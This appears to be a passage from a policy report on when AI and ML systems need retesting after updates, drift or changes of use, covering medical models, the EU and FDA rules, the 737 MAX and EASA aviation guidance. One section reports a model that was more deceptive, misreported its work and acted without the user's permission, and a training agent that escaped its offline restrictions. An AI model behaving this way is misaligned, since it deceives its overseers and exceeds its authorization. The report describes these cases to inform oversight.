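| Never update | None | 0.75 |
| Retrain every year | 5 retrainings | 0.94 |
| Update when monitoring shows a decline | 1 retraining, 2 recalibrations | 1.01 |

Triggered updating gave the better result with fewer and less extensive changes. Most of the improvement, however, came from updating the model at all, and the comparison covered only one model in one health system. The trigger also relied on outcomes, which the VA could collect soon after each procedure, so the result is not evidence for triggers based on input drift alone.

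The outdated model would have misled managers as well as doctors. The VA compares its 18 regions by whether they have more or fewer injuries than predicted. Because the original model predicted too many, most regions appeared to be doing better than expected. Both updated versions showed that 16 regions were average and that two were getting worse.

The Perth study tested only schedules, but more of them. The table gives the average daily error in predicted beds over five years.

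| Retraining | Average error (beds a day) |
|---|---|
| Weekly | 2.6 |
| Monthly | 2.7 |
| Every three months | 3.7 |
| Every six months | 3.5 |
| Yearly | 4.1 |
| Every two years | 3.9 |
| Every three years | 5.9 |
| Never | 7.7 |

Monthly retraining was not significantly worse than weekly retraining. At intervals longer than a month, errors generally grew with the interval, although retraining every two years did slightly better than retraining every year. That was probably luck, since a schedule does well if a retraining happens to fall soon after a large change, and no one can arrange that in advance.

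Neither study compared triggered updating with monthly retraining, so a frequent schedule might match a good trigger. Perth could retrain monthly because it learns within hours or days whether a child was admitted, but a lender that waits two years for defaults could not. Each retraining would take about five minutes on the hospital's machines, and approval would take more work. Monthly retraining produces 12 new versions a year, and someone has to decide whether each is fit for use, whereas the triggered VA model changed three times in six years. Williams and colleagues suggest retraining whenever calibration crosses a threshold, and possibly at least monthly.

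### Monitoring in practice

Khattak, Subasri and colleagues (2023) list drift detection as a standard component in *MLHOps*, a guide to running models in health care. They add that the least automated hospitals, where data scientists hand over a finished model and rarely update it, typically lack continuous monitoring. Developers often don't supply a baseline to monitor against. *Early Warning Systems for Acute Kidney Injury Prediction Before Clinical Onset* (2026) cites an earlier review which found that studies of machine-learning models for kidney injury seldom reported calibration, the measure that decayed first in the VA hospitals.

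Regulators had some of the necessary powers before they wrote any rules for machine learning. *Responsible and Regulatory Conform Machine Learning for Medicine* (Petersen, Potdevin and colleagues, 2022) explains that general device law in the United States and the European Union already required manufacturers to specify a product's intended use and monitor the product after sale. *Emerging technologies for early risk stratification and precision management* (2026), a review of diabetic kidney disease, cites more specific guidance that has followed from the Food and Drug Administration and the National Institute of Standards and Technology on documentation, audit trails and control of changes. The review also makes its own recommendation that hospitals set thresholds in advance, recalibrate a model when it crosses one, and retrain it only if recalibration fails.

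Device law requires the manufacturer to monitor its model, but the hospital has the outcome records. Epic could not have learned from its own data center that its model was missing two-thirds of the sepsis cases in Michigan. A certification would have to state who measures performance at each site, how often, and who receives the results.

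## Which events should trigger recertification

Outcome records reveal a decline only after it has affected some patients. But the cause is often a decision that someone knew about much earlier, such as installing an update, buying a new scanner or using the model on another ward. A **trigger event** is a change or incident that obliges the authority to review a certification before the next scheduled date. The review starts with a **change impact analysis**, a documented judgment of which parts of the system the event affects and which evidence the developer or hospital must produce again. Most reviews should therefore require much less than a full retest.

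### Five sources of trigger events

| Source | Examples | Who usually knows first | Evidence in doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | New weights or training data, a rewritten prompt, an added tool | The developer or operator | Test results from the old version |
| Its platform | A new sensor, preprocessing step, compiler or chip | The supplier or the hospital's engineers | Tests run on the old equipment |
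| Its use | A new task, new users, permission to act without approval | The users and their manager | The match between test cases and real ones; tests of how staff respond |
| Its surroundings | New neighboring equipment, a new adversary, another season | Local staff, or nobody | The match between test cases and real ones; the relation between input and outcome |
| Its record | An accident, a near miss, a failed assumption | The people who were there | The claim that failed, in every system that relies on it |

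An operator can change a language model's behavior without retraining it, either by rewriting its prompt (the standing instructions that accompany every request) or by connecting it to a tool such as a web browser. Neither step alters the model's weights, so a certificate that identifies a system only by its weights would not reflect either change.

Platform changes can cause errors even when the model stays the same. In *Towards CRISP-ML(Q)*, a guide to building and maintaining machine-learning systems, Studer, Bui and colleagues (2020) warn that an update elsewhere can change the units of a signal. If a laboratory starts reporting creatinine, a blood marker of kidney function, in micromoles per liter instead of milligrams per deciliter, a normal reading of 1 becomes about 88. A kidney-injury model will then treat healthy patients as gravely ill. A check on plausible ranges would catch this.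 The effects of a new chip or compiler are harder to notice, because it may only round numbers differently and change the answer in a few cases near the threshold. Studer and colleagues also list sensors that grow noisier with age. No single event marks that change, so only monitoring or a scheduled test will find it.

A new use can develop gradually. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, describes a company that licenses a general-purpose assistant for all its employees. Human resources staff begin using it to summarize résumés, and some then use it to compare candidates. The software hasn't changed, and nobody has decided to use it for hiring. The vendor can see little of what its customers do, and the people who know about the change may not realize that it matters.

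A model's surroundings include other models. In another of Schnurr's examples, one hospital system estimates each patient's risk before surgery, and a second uses that estimate to set its alarm thresholds on the ward. Suppose the first system doubles every risk, and the second applies tight thresholds to patients rated above 10 percent. A patient with a true risk of 6 percent is rated at 12 percent and gets close monitoring. When the vendor corrects the first system, the patient's rating falls to 6 percent and the second system applies loose thresholds. The first system is now more accurate, but the second may miss patients it used to catch. The vendor's change to its own model also changed the ward system's surroundings, and whoever certified the ward system may never hear of it.

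An event in the record shows that someone was wrong about the system, even though the system itself has not changed. If a hospital certified a sepsis model on the assumption that a doctor would see each alert within ten minutes, but the logs show that it takes an hour, the model may not provide the benefit the hospital expected. Other certificates may rest on the same assumption, so the review should cover those too. Near misses are especially useful because they expose a fault before it harms anyone, but learning from them depends on staff reporting mistakes that had no consequences.

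### An improvement with 200 new errors

A developer can truthfully report that a new version is more accurate even though it is worse for some patients. Suppose a hospital runs both versions on the same 10,000 cases, and accuracy rises from 95 to 96 percent.

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 9,300 | 200 | 9,500 |
| Old version wrong | 300 | 200 | 500 |
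| Total | 9,600 | 400 | 10,000 |

The new version fixes 300 old errors and makes 200 new ones, which are hidden regressions. Half of its remaining errors are in cases that the old version got right. The change in accuracy depends only on the difference between the two numbers:

Change in accuracy = (errors fixed − errors introduced) / number of cases

A version that fixed 100 errors and introduced none would also score 96 percent, as would one that fixed 500 and introduced 400. A significance test on the gain doesn't distinguish these cases. If fixes and new errors were equally likely, 500 changed answers would split at least as unevenly as 300 to 200 less than once in 100,000 trials, so the improvement is almost certainly real, but the update still introduced 200 new errors.

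New errors matter most if they are concentrated in one group. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 patients have kidney disease, and the old version was right about 475 of them. If 100 of the new errors and none of the fixes are in this group, its accuracy drops from 95 to 75 percent while overall accuracy rises. Errors spread evenly across patients can also do harm, because staff have learned to double-check the old version where it was unreliable, but not where the new version makes mistakes.

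Comparing two versions this way takes fewer labels than a fresh test of accuracy. When a model chooses between two answers, every disagreement between the versions is either a fix or a new error. The hospital can run both versions on 10,000 recent patients without knowing the outcomes, then have specialists label only the 500 cases where the versions disagree. This counts every fix and new error, but it doesn't measure the accuracy of either version, since both may be wrong where they agree. The hospital can then look at who the 200 patients with new errors are and how serious each error would have been, and refuse the update if it fails a minimum standard for any important group.

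### How European and American rules draw the line

The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as many of those in medical devices and hiring, to pass a conformity assessment before they go on sale. This assessment checks that a system meets the Act's requirements. Schnurr explains that the Act defines a **substantial modification** as a later change that the initial assessment did not foresee or plan, and that either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the purpose for which it was assessed. The modified system counts as new and must be assessed again. If a third party such as a hospital makes the change, it takes on the duties of the provider, the company responsible for the system.

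The EU has postponed these duties. According to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, they apply from December 2, 2027 to systems classified by their use, and from August 2, 2028 to systems covered by product-safety law, such as medical devices.

The Blue Guide, the European Commission's handbook on product rules, says that manufacturers reassessing a modified product don't have to redo tests on aspects the modification doesn't affect. The AI Act doesn't require a new assessment when a system changes by continuing to learn in use, as long as the provider set out the changes in advance and the initial assessment covered them.

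Schnurr uses a retailer's hiring software to show how uncertain the line is. The retailer bought it to rank applicants for entry-level jobs. If it starts using the software to judge existing employees for promotion, feeds in attendance records and adds video analysis, the modification is probably substantial. It is less clear what happens if the retailer

- ranks applicants for every job it advertises;
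- retrains the model regularly on the latest twelve months of applications, which may shift its accuracy for some groups;
- changes the scoring weights and the cut-off through the vendor's own settings page; or
- receives an update in which the vendor has replaced the underlying language model.

Whether a change triggers reassessment depends partly on what the provider wrote in the initial assessment. A provider that describes its future changes broadly will face fewer reassessments later. General-purpose assistants have no initial assessment of this kind to compare a change with. In June 2026 the EU's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on these questions. Schnurr urges it to exclude routine updates from the rule, so that providers aren't discouraged from improving their products. His paper belongs to a series supported by Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, and companies like these would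 benefit from a narrow reading of the rule. The argument is still reasonable, because a hospital that must pay for a new assessment to fix a known fault may leave it unfixed.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) makes the manufacturer be more specific. A **predetermined change control plan** lets a company get future changes to a medical device approved together with the device. The FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that a plan describe the intended modifications, explain how the company will develop, validate and implement them, and assess their impact. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) notes that the guidance also includes a flowchart for deciding when a change still needs a new submission.

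The FDA's previous edition of the guidance (2024) explained that decision step by step:

1. If the plan lists the change and the company has followed the plan's test procedure, the company can install the change and keep a record.
2. If the plan doesn't list the change, the ordinary rules apply. For most devices, the company needs a new submission if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or is a major change of intended use.
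3. If the plan lists the change but the company hasn't followed the procedure, or the new version has failed it, the company will probably need a new submission.

A plan might allow yearly retraining of a sepsis model, provided that sensitivity stays at 80 percent or more. If the retrained model reaches only 78 percent, the company can keep the old version or apply to the FDA. If it installs the new one anyway, the device becomes illegal to sell and the agency can have it seized.

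A plan's strength depends on its pass marks, which the company has to set before it knows the results. A poorly chosen pass mark can still let a bad update through. For example, the version with 200 new errors would satisfy any plan that looked only at overall accuracy. The 2024 guidance partly guarded against this by asking companies to show that a modified device remains safe and effective for all the populations it is meant for.

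Both sets of rules cover changes that someone makes to the system or its purpose. The University of Michigan had to pause the Epic Sepsis Model's alerts because of Covid-19, but the pandemic would not have counted as a modification because it changed neither the model nor its purpose. Regulators rely on monitoring after sale to catch such events. A change in the surroundings can trigger recertification only if the certificate states the conditions it depends on, such as the mix of patients.

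### OpenAI's tests and the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

The companies that build the most advanced general-purpose models have written their own rules for retesting. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework applied to new flagship models, to significant changes in how the company offered an existing model, such as letting customers fine-tune it (train it further on their own data), and to small updates that brought an unexpectedly large gain in capability. These triggers are designed to find models that have become able to do severe harm, for example through cyberattacks, so a new version that is less honest but no more capable than the last would not trigger retesting.

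OpenAI also tests for that kind of fault. On September 28, 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in ChatGPT and Codex in October. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* cites Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model did worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations. It was more deceptive and did not always report accurately what it had done. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that it sometimes continued a task without asking the user's permission and relied on outside tools when this was unsafe.

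The same model had also improved in one way: it was less inclined to give up when a task became difficult. Jain described a trade-off in remarks quoted in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), saying that Astra "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorization and on reporting its work. A model that persists through obstacles may also persist past the limits of what it was told to do. If OpenAI had combined the results into one score, the gain could have hidden the loss, as in the example of the 10,000 cases.

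The case is good evidence that a comparison with the previous version can stop a release, but weaker evidence of how strict the test was. The reports don't name the two evaluations or give any scores, and OpenAI both set the standard and judged the result. Stopping an unreleased model also disrupts customers less than withdrawing one they rely on, because they can keep using the old version. The old version isn't necessarily safer than its predecessors. Mint reports that the UK AI Security Institute found GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had already released, more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5 to carry out unauthorized attacks on software suppliers in simulations.

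A training incident the same month prompted a broader response. On September 20, an agent that was supposed to work offline got around its restrictions and reached a public chatbot. The monitoring system alerted OpenAI after 15 minutes, and the company stopped the training run about two and a half hours later. It then halted training, evaluation and tool use for its most powerful models until it had taken further precautions. According to OpenAI, the agent was not GPT-6.1 Astra. The failure in one model cast doubt on the controls around the others, so the review had to cover them too.

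### A hosted model that changes without notice

Many organizations send each case over the internet to a model on the developer's computers, where the developer can change the weights, prompt or filters at any time. Schnurr describes tests in which developers send randomly selected users to an updated model and compare the results, so two hospitals on the same service could be using different models on the same day.

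The law gives the customer limited help. Schnurr finds that the AI Act has few rules on how companies must tell one another about modifications. A supplier whose model is part of a high-risk system must agree in writing to provide the information and technical access needed for compliance, but the Act leaves the details to the contract.

A hospital can detect many changes itself by sending the same test cases every day and comparing the answers. If a new version gives a different answer in 5 percent of cases, as in the earlier example, 100 test cases have a 99 percent chance of showing at least one difference, and 20 cases have a 64 percent chance. If the developer sends only a random tenth of requests to the new version, the chance with 100 daily cases is 39 percent on the first day and 92 percent after five days. Some language models give varying answers to the same case even when nothing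 has changed, so the hospital first has to measure how much the answers normally vary.

These tests show, often within a day, that something has changed, but not what changed or whether it did harm. A regression confined to a rare disease may affect none of the test cases. The tests also can't restore the old version. Studer and colleagues advise keeping a previous model ready as a fallback, but a customer can't do that without a copy of the model.

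The hospital therefore has to rely mainly on its contract with the developer. The contract should name a fixed version, require notice before any change, and keep the old version available long enough for the hospital to compare the two. The developer may sometimes have to repair a security flaw the same day. In that case, it could give notice immediately afterwards, and doctors could check the model's outputs by hand until the hospital finishes the comparison. If a developer won't agree to any of this, the certifying authority has no fixed version to certify, and it should refuse to certify the model for decisions that could kill a patient.

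### Many small updates

Small updates can add up to a large change even if none of them triggers a review. Suppose the rules require a review only if an update lowers accuracy by more than half a percentage point. If a developer issues one update a month and each lowers accuracy by exactly half a point, the model's accuracy will fall from 95 to 89 percent in a year without a review.

The solution is to compare each update with the certified version as well as with the previous one. A loss accumulated over many updates is also far easier to detect than the small loss from a single update. By the formula used earlier for random samples, a hospital would need about 12,100 labels for an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall from 95 to 94.5 percent, but only about 110 to detect a fall from 95 to 89 percent.

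American medical device law contains a version of this rule. A company can often get a new device cleared by showing it is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. If the older device has a change control plan, the FDA must compare the new device with the older one as it was before any changes under the plan. A series of planned updates therefore can't lower the standard for later products unnoticed. The baseline moves only after the FDA reviews and clears a modified device in a new submission. The rule applies to new submissions, so a company that wants the same protection between updates has to write it into the plan.

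Comparison with the certified version works best if the hospital keeps that version and runs it on today's patients. Otherwise the hospital can't separate the effect of the updates from the effect of changed surroundings. For example, a model had 95 percent accuracy when the hospital certified it, and the current version has 93 percent. If the certified version would now achieve only 92 percent, the changed surroundings have lowered accuracy by three points and the updates have raised it by one, so undoing the updates would reduce accuracy further.

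Accuracy is only one measure, and twelve updates can change a model in ways that none of the twelve separate reviews considered. Schnurr suggests checking periodically whether minor updates have together become a substantial modification, and admits that this would add to the cost of compliance. Similarly, an earlier version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from October 2024, required a comprehensive new assessment of the company's own models once six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated, even if none was notable on its own. Anthropic used calendar time because it had no more precise way to estimate the combined effect of these improvements.

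## Recertifying modified avionics software and learned components

Aviation regulators have dealt with changes to certified software for about forty years, and they have a detailed method for deciding how much of the earlier evidence each change puts in doubt. Each approval covers one fixed design. When the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues a type certificate for an aircraft model, it approves a particular set of drawings and specifications, and every aircraft the manufacturer builds under the certificate must match them. Each piece of software has a part number, so a mechanic can check which version is on board.

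A type certificate has no expiry date, and nobody re-examines the whole design on a schedule. Manufacturers must report certain failures, and the FAA can order operators to correct an unsafe condition. Otherwise the approval stands until someone wants to change the design, so the system depends heavily on judging changes correctly.

### From requirement to code to test

DO-178C is an airborne software standard from RTCA, an American standards body, and its European counterpart, EUROCAE. The FAA's *AC 20-115D* (2017) accepts it as a way to show that software complies with the law, and nearly all manufacturers use it. Before applying it, engineers assess how the failure of each function would affect the aircraft, and the worst outcome determines the software's assurance level.

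| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | What the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: usually the loss of the aircraft | 71 | Every statement, every decision, and each condition's separate effect on a decision |
| B | Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 69 | Every statement and both outcomes of every decision |
| C | Major: much more work for the crew, possibly injuries | 62 | Every statement |
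| D | Minor: slightly more work for the crew | 26 | No set amount of code |
| E | None | 0 | Nothing |

The objectives are mostly reviews, analyses and tests. At level A, someone other than the developer must carry out 30 of them. The standard sets no failure rate for software, because tests can't demonstrate rates as low as those required when a failure would be catastrophic.

Tracing connects these activities. Suppose an airliner must warn its pilots when the air pressure in the cabin falls to the level found at 10,000 feet. Engineers turn this into software requirements, then into more detailed ones, and then into code. They record which lines implement each requirement and which tests check it. They can then use the record to find requirements that were never implemented, as well as code that serves no requirement and may do something nobody asked for.

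The strictest test rule requires tests to show that each condition in a decision can affect the result by itself. For example, the software might warn the pilots if the pressure is low and at least one of two sensors is working. These three conditions have eight true-or-false combinations, but four well-chosen tests are enough to satisfy the rule. With 20 conditions, the minimum is 21 tests, compared with about a million combinations.

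### Change impact analysis

The same records show what a modification affects. El Alto airport in Bolivia is more than 13,000 feet above sea level, so an aircraft with the 10,000-foot rule would give a false warning on every landing there. Suppose the manufacturer raises the limit to 14,000 feet for landings at high airports. The edit may take only a few lines, but the software now needs the airport's elevation as an input, which adds a new way to fail. If another function uses the warning signal to prompt the pilots to descend, it will also act later, although nobody edited it.

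The FAA's *AC 00-69* advises manufacturers to analyze the requirements, design and code that a change affects, as well as those they modified. The analysis should also cover the software's inputs and outputs and its configuration data, especially data that switches functions on or off. For each item, it describes the effect of the change and identifies the work needed to satisfy DO-178C again. Engineers can leave the rest of the evidence alone. If 60 of 4,000 tests trace to the affected requirements, only those 60 need attention, although many companies rerun all their automated tests anyway because it costs little.

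The analysis can miss effects that engineers don't look for. The Aerospace Industries Association (AIA, 2022) notes that manufacturers have well-established ways to analyze changes to systems, software and hardware, but must now also consider cybersecurity. For example, a new maintenance port could give an attacker a way in without changing any flight function.

### Minor and major changes

Under American law, a change is minor if it has no appreciable effect on weight, balance, structural strength, reliability, operating characteristics or any other characteristic that affects airworthiness, and major otherwise. The FAA can let a manufacturer approve minor changes by an agreed method before submitting evidence. For a major change, the manufacturer must show that the modified aircraft meets the rules, though the manufacturer's own staff often do much of the checking on the FAA's behalf.

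Whether a change is classified as major or minor depends little on how many lines were edited. Changing one number in a flight-control program can be major, while rewriting a whole module for readability can be minor if its behavior stays the same.

Under the FAA's changed product rule, a significant change to an aircraft generally has to meet current safety standards instead of those in force when the FAA first approved the aircraft. The rule exempts areas the change doesn't affect, and cases where meeting the newer standard would add little to safety or be impractical. Boeing developed the 737 MAX under this rule, as a new version of an aircraft the FAA first certified in 1967.

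### How the 737 MAX's software outgrew its safety assessment

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward. When the wing met the oncoming air at a steep angle (a high angle of attack), the engines made the nose rise more easily and the control column feel too light. To correct this, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that tilts the horizontal tail to push the nose down. Boeing expanded what MCAS could do during development.

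| | Original design | Design from March 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Where it acts | High speed | High and low speed |
| What sets it off | High angle of attack and strong g-forces | High angle of attack alone |
| Largest movement of the tail per activation | 0.6 degrees | 2.5 degrees |

Removing the g-force condition allowed one faulty angle-of-attack sensor to set off MCAS. MCAS could also start again after the pilots corrected the tail's movement. Two activations without a correction would move the tail by 5 degrees.

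Boeing had rated an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as a major failure rather than a catastrophic one, assuming that pilots would recognize and counter it within seconds, and it kept that rating after the redesign. Indonesia's final report on the first crash found that the simulator tests behind the assessment had never let MCAS move the tail by the full 2.5 degrees. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the tests also reproduced the tail's movement without the broken sensor behind it, so the test pilots never faced the shaking control column and conflicting warnings that came with a real failure.

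In October 2018, a Lion Air MAX with a faulty sensor crashed off Indonesia after MCAS pushed its nose down more than 20 times. An Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in March 2019. The two accidents killed 346 people.

The FAA commissioned the Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR), a panel of aviation authorities, to examine the 737 MAX's certification. JATR's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) found that MCAS was "not evaluated as a complete and integrated function" in the documents the FAA received. AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019) adds that the FAA knew too little about the system to assess Boeing's plans for certifying it. It also reports that the panel cited "undue pressures" on Boeing employees who did certification work. The Transportation Department's inspector general later reported that FAA flight-test staff knew about the 2016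 redesign, but key certification engineers didn't.

The inquiries disagreed about how far to change the rules. JATR recommended that regulators evaluate how every change affects the whole aircraft. A special committee that advised the Transportation Department concluded that treating the MAX as an entirely new aircraft would not necessarily have made it safer.

MCAS is an awkward case for change impact analysis because Boeing redesigned it before the FAA certified the aircraft, and because the software met its requirements. Developers can use DO-178C to show that code meets its requirements, but those requirements and the assurance level come from a safety assessment that people must reopen when the facts behind it change. A hospital would make the same mistake if it certified a sepsis model to advise doctors, later let it order antibiotics, and kept the original judgment that a false alarm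 was harmless.

Within ten days of the first crash, the FAA ordered airlines to add instructions on the failure to their flight manuals, but it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. In December 2018, the FAA estimated that up to 15 more fatal crashes could occur over the fleet's lifetime without a fix. The review had started, but the interim instructions still relied on pilots reacting as Boeing had assumed.

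The aircraft stayed grounded for 20 months after the second crash. In a preliminary summary of its review, the FAA listed the use of a single sensor and the repeated commands as the first two safety issues. The new software compares two sensors, acts only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high, and can't push the nose down harder than the pilots can pull it up. In December 2020, Congress required manufacturers to disclose to the FAA any system that can operate critical flight controls without a pilot's command.

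### Why a neural network strains the method

A neural network passes its inputs through layers of simple calculations that use millions of internal numbers called weights. Suppose an aircraft uses such a network to find the runway in a camera picture. The code is mostly a loop that multiplies and adds, and a handful of pictures can exercise every line. Those tests would look nearly complete under the coverage rules of DO-178C, but they would have checked almost none of the network's behavior, which depends on the weights.

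Tracing runs into the same difficulty. "Find runways in rain" is a requirement, but no group of weights implements only that requirement. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), SAE International and EUROCAE's slides for an FAA meeting, identifies this as the gap in current certification: the machine produces the low-level design, and engineers can't trace that design directly to what the aircraft needs. The title refers to a machine learning standard that SAE International, an engineering standards body, is writing with EUROCAE.

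Retraining makes change impact analysis much less useful. If engineers add 5,000 pictures of wet runways, the training algorithm adjusts nearly all the weights, including those that matter on dry runways. Any output may have changed, so engineers can't use the analysis to select 60 tests out of 4,000. As with the earlier update that fixed 300 errors and introduced 200, only a comparison across the whole range of cases will show what changed.

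A good development process also provides less assurance for learned components than for conventional software. The FAA's 2017 circular lets manufacturers reuse a process on new projects if it has no known deficiencies and has already produced certified software that was at least as critical. But two training runs with the same data and code can produce networks that make different errors because they started from different random weights, so a sound process can still produce a second network that is worse at finding wet runways.

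The method still works for the parts of the system outside the network. The draft standard groups the model and the data processing it needs into a "machine learning constituent", which engineers treat as one unit. Existing standards still cover the display, the camera's power supply and the rest of the aircraft. If the constituent's inputs, outputs and permitted errors stay the same, retraining the model requires a full retest of that unit but not of everything around it. A hospital could draw a similar boundary around a model and the software that prepares its data.

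### Learning assurance and the operational design domain

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposes to fill the gap with **learning assurance**. EASA's concept paper on machine learning (2024) defines this as planned actions that show, with adequate confidence, that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process and that the model meets its requirements for performance, generalization and robustness to disturbances. The evidence therefore concerns the data and the finished model more than individual lines of code.

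Developers first specify the conditions in which the model has to work. The operational domain describes the conditions for the whole system, and the **operational design domain** describes those for the machine-learning constituent. The runway finder's operational design domain might cover daylight approaches to paved runways with at least five kilometers of visibility.

The data must represent that domain. Suppose its designers divide five conditions, such as visibility and the height of the sun, into four bands each. That gives 1,024 combinations, and 100 pictures of each would total about 102,000. Pictures from ordinary flights would leave many combinations empty, because pilots rarely meet low sun, haze and a wet runway together. According to Halldale's article *Navigating the Runway*, in which EASA explains its proposed rules, organizations will have to trace where their data came from,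 control its quality, and keep the training, validation and test data independent.

**Generalization** is a model's ability to perform as well on new cases as on the ones used to develop it. EASA asks for a numerical bound on the shortfall. For a finished model and n independent test cases, one standard bound holds with probability 1 − δ:

True error rate ≤ measured error rate + √(ln(1/δ) / (2n))

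With 10,000 test pictures and 95 percent confidence, the margin is 1.2 percentage points, so a runway finder that fails on 2 percent of the pictures could have a true error rate of up to 3.2 percent. Reducing the margin to 0.1 points would take about 1.5 million pictures. Successive frames from one landing are too alike to count as independent. The margin also applies only to flights that resemble the test set.

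Repeated recertification weakens the bound further. If a developer trains 20 versions, tests them all on the same 10,000 pictures and submits the best, the margin rises to 1.7 points, because one version may have done well by luck. If the developer also uses each result to design the next version, even that margin is too small. A certifying authority should therefore keep some test cases secret and replace them periodically.

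Developers must also check the model in the form that will fly. They usually train a network on large computers and then compress it for a smaller chip on the aircraft. If they store each weight between −1 and 1 as one of 256 evenly spaced values, rounding can change it by up to about 0.004. These errors may mostly cancel out, or they may make the network miss a runway that it barely detected before compression. EASA therefore distinguishes the trained model from the inference model, the version that runs in service, and expects checks on both.

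These methods are not yet good enough for the most safety-critical functions. EASA's 2024 paper says there is still no agreed way to show compliance with some objectives at the highest levels. It initially excludes supervised learning, in which a model learns from labeled examples, from aircraft software at levels A and B, and it limits learning without labels to level D or lower. The draft SAE and EUROCAE standard also allows nothing above level C for aircraft, but for air traffic control software it would allow a level that EASA's paper excludes.

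### Frozen models and monitoring in service

EASA's proposal doesn't allow a safety-related model to keep learning in flight. Developers retrain it on the ground and introduce the new version through a documented change process. This keeps each approval tied to one configuration, but it also delays improvements.

The SAE and EUROCAE slides treat a deployed model as ordinary software that is "either correct and qualified" or "incorrect and not qualified". This gives a clear rule for deciding which version may fly, but it doesn't account for how an unchanged model's performance can decline over time, as it did with the kidney-injury models in veterans' hospitals. Something similar has happened in aviation without machine learning. When airports replaced incandescent approach lights with cooler LEDs, the infrared cameras that help pilots land in fog had trouble detecting the new lights.

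EASA expects monitoring after approval. Organizations would have to define performance indicators, detect deviations and keep records for inspectors and accident investigators. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) suggests asking applicants how they will detect data drift, declining performance and misuse. CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper* reports that Guillaume Soudain, who runs EASA's AI program, said a system for detecting nearby aircraft could win approval early in 2026, with continuous safety assessment in service.

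The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that AI systems need to be reassessed periodically as well as when something changes. Monitoring currently relies on companies choosing the right indicators in advance. An aircraft can detect fog that exceeds its approved limits more easily than it can detect that it has failed to spot a runway.

### The state of the rules in late 2026

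Neither the European rules nor the industry standard is final.

- **General rules.** EASA published its first proposed rules, NPA 2025-07, on November 10, 2025. They cover systems that assist people or work with them, and respond to the high-risk requirements of the EU's AI Act. Comments closed in March 2026. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, EASA had yet to publish its responses in September.
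- **Rules for each part of aviation.** A second proposal will apply the general framework to areas such as aircraft design and air traffic control. Unmanned Airspace reported that EASA planned it for 2026.
- **Technical guidance.** A draft third edition of the concept paper, which EASA (2026) opened for comment until August 12, adds advanced automation and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error.
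- **The SAE and EUROCAE standard.** The first ballot drew about 1,800 comments. The target for publication was June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the working group's page, still lists the document as a draft and gives December 31, 2026 as the new date. A report on reinforcement learning should follow in June 2027.

The first edition of the standard covers only models that learn from labeled examples and do not change in service. A manufacturer can already use the concept paper to prepare for an approval, but there is no settled procedure yet for recertifying a retrained model.

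### Does re-approval discourage improvements?

Manufacturers have long objected that expensive approvals keep safer equipment out of aircraft, and the objection has some merit. Suppose a traffic-detection model misses 4 percent of nearby aircraft and a retrained version misses 3 percent. If approval takes a year, during which the fleet meets 10,000 other aircraft, the old model will miss 100 more than the new one would have.

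Regulators ask for less evidence where the risk is lower. In 2014 the FAA simplified the approval of angle-of-attack indicators, which help pilots avoid stalls, for small aircraft. Manufacturers could declare that a device met an industry standard, as long as it only supplemented the required instruments. EASA likewise says that the effort required for an AI system should match both the safety risk and how much people rely on the system. A tool may need no separate approval if someone fully and independently checks its outputs, but it needs approval if people rely on it without such checks.

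This answer works only if the risk rating is right. MCAS met the requirements for a system whose failure is rated "major", but its failure could be catastrophic. So a developer that asks for a lighter review of a retrained model should first have to show that the model's permissions, users and surroundings still match those assumed in the original safety assessment.

The objection is also weaker for retesting than for re-approval as a whole. Once a developer has a good set of test pictures, running a new model on all of them may take only hours. New flight tests, fresh data and an inspector's time cost far more, and change impact analysis can still limit those. If a retrained runway finder has the same camera, display and operating limits, developers have little reason to repeat the tests of how pilots read the display. But if it now reports runways a second later, those tests need repeating,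 even if it finds more runways.

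## The Defense Department's move to continuous test and evaluation

The Defense Department also has to weigh testing an improvement against delaying it, but its systems face an enemy trying to make them fail. Its security approvals for software have moved from scheduled renewal to continuous monitoring, much as its personnel vetting has. Its rules for testing whether a system works have changed more slowly.

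### Developmental tests, operational tests and fielding

Traditionally, developmental testing comes first. Engineers check whether a system meets its technical specifications, such as whether a radar can detect a small aircraft at 100 miles. Operational testing follows, in which ordinary service members use the system in realistic conditions, often against troops who play the enemy. Each military service has an operational test agency separate from the office buying the system.

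Congress created the post of Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 to get an independent view of test results. A major weapons program can build a limited number of early units, but it can't move to full production until it has completed an operational test and the director has reported on the results.

This sequence suits a tank whose design hardly changes once production starts, but software changes much faster. If an operational test and its report take nine months and the developer releases a version every month, the report on version 1 arrives as version 10 goes into service. Since 2020, the department has required programs on its software acquisition track to deliver new capabilities at least once a year, and in March 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made that track the preferred one for software.

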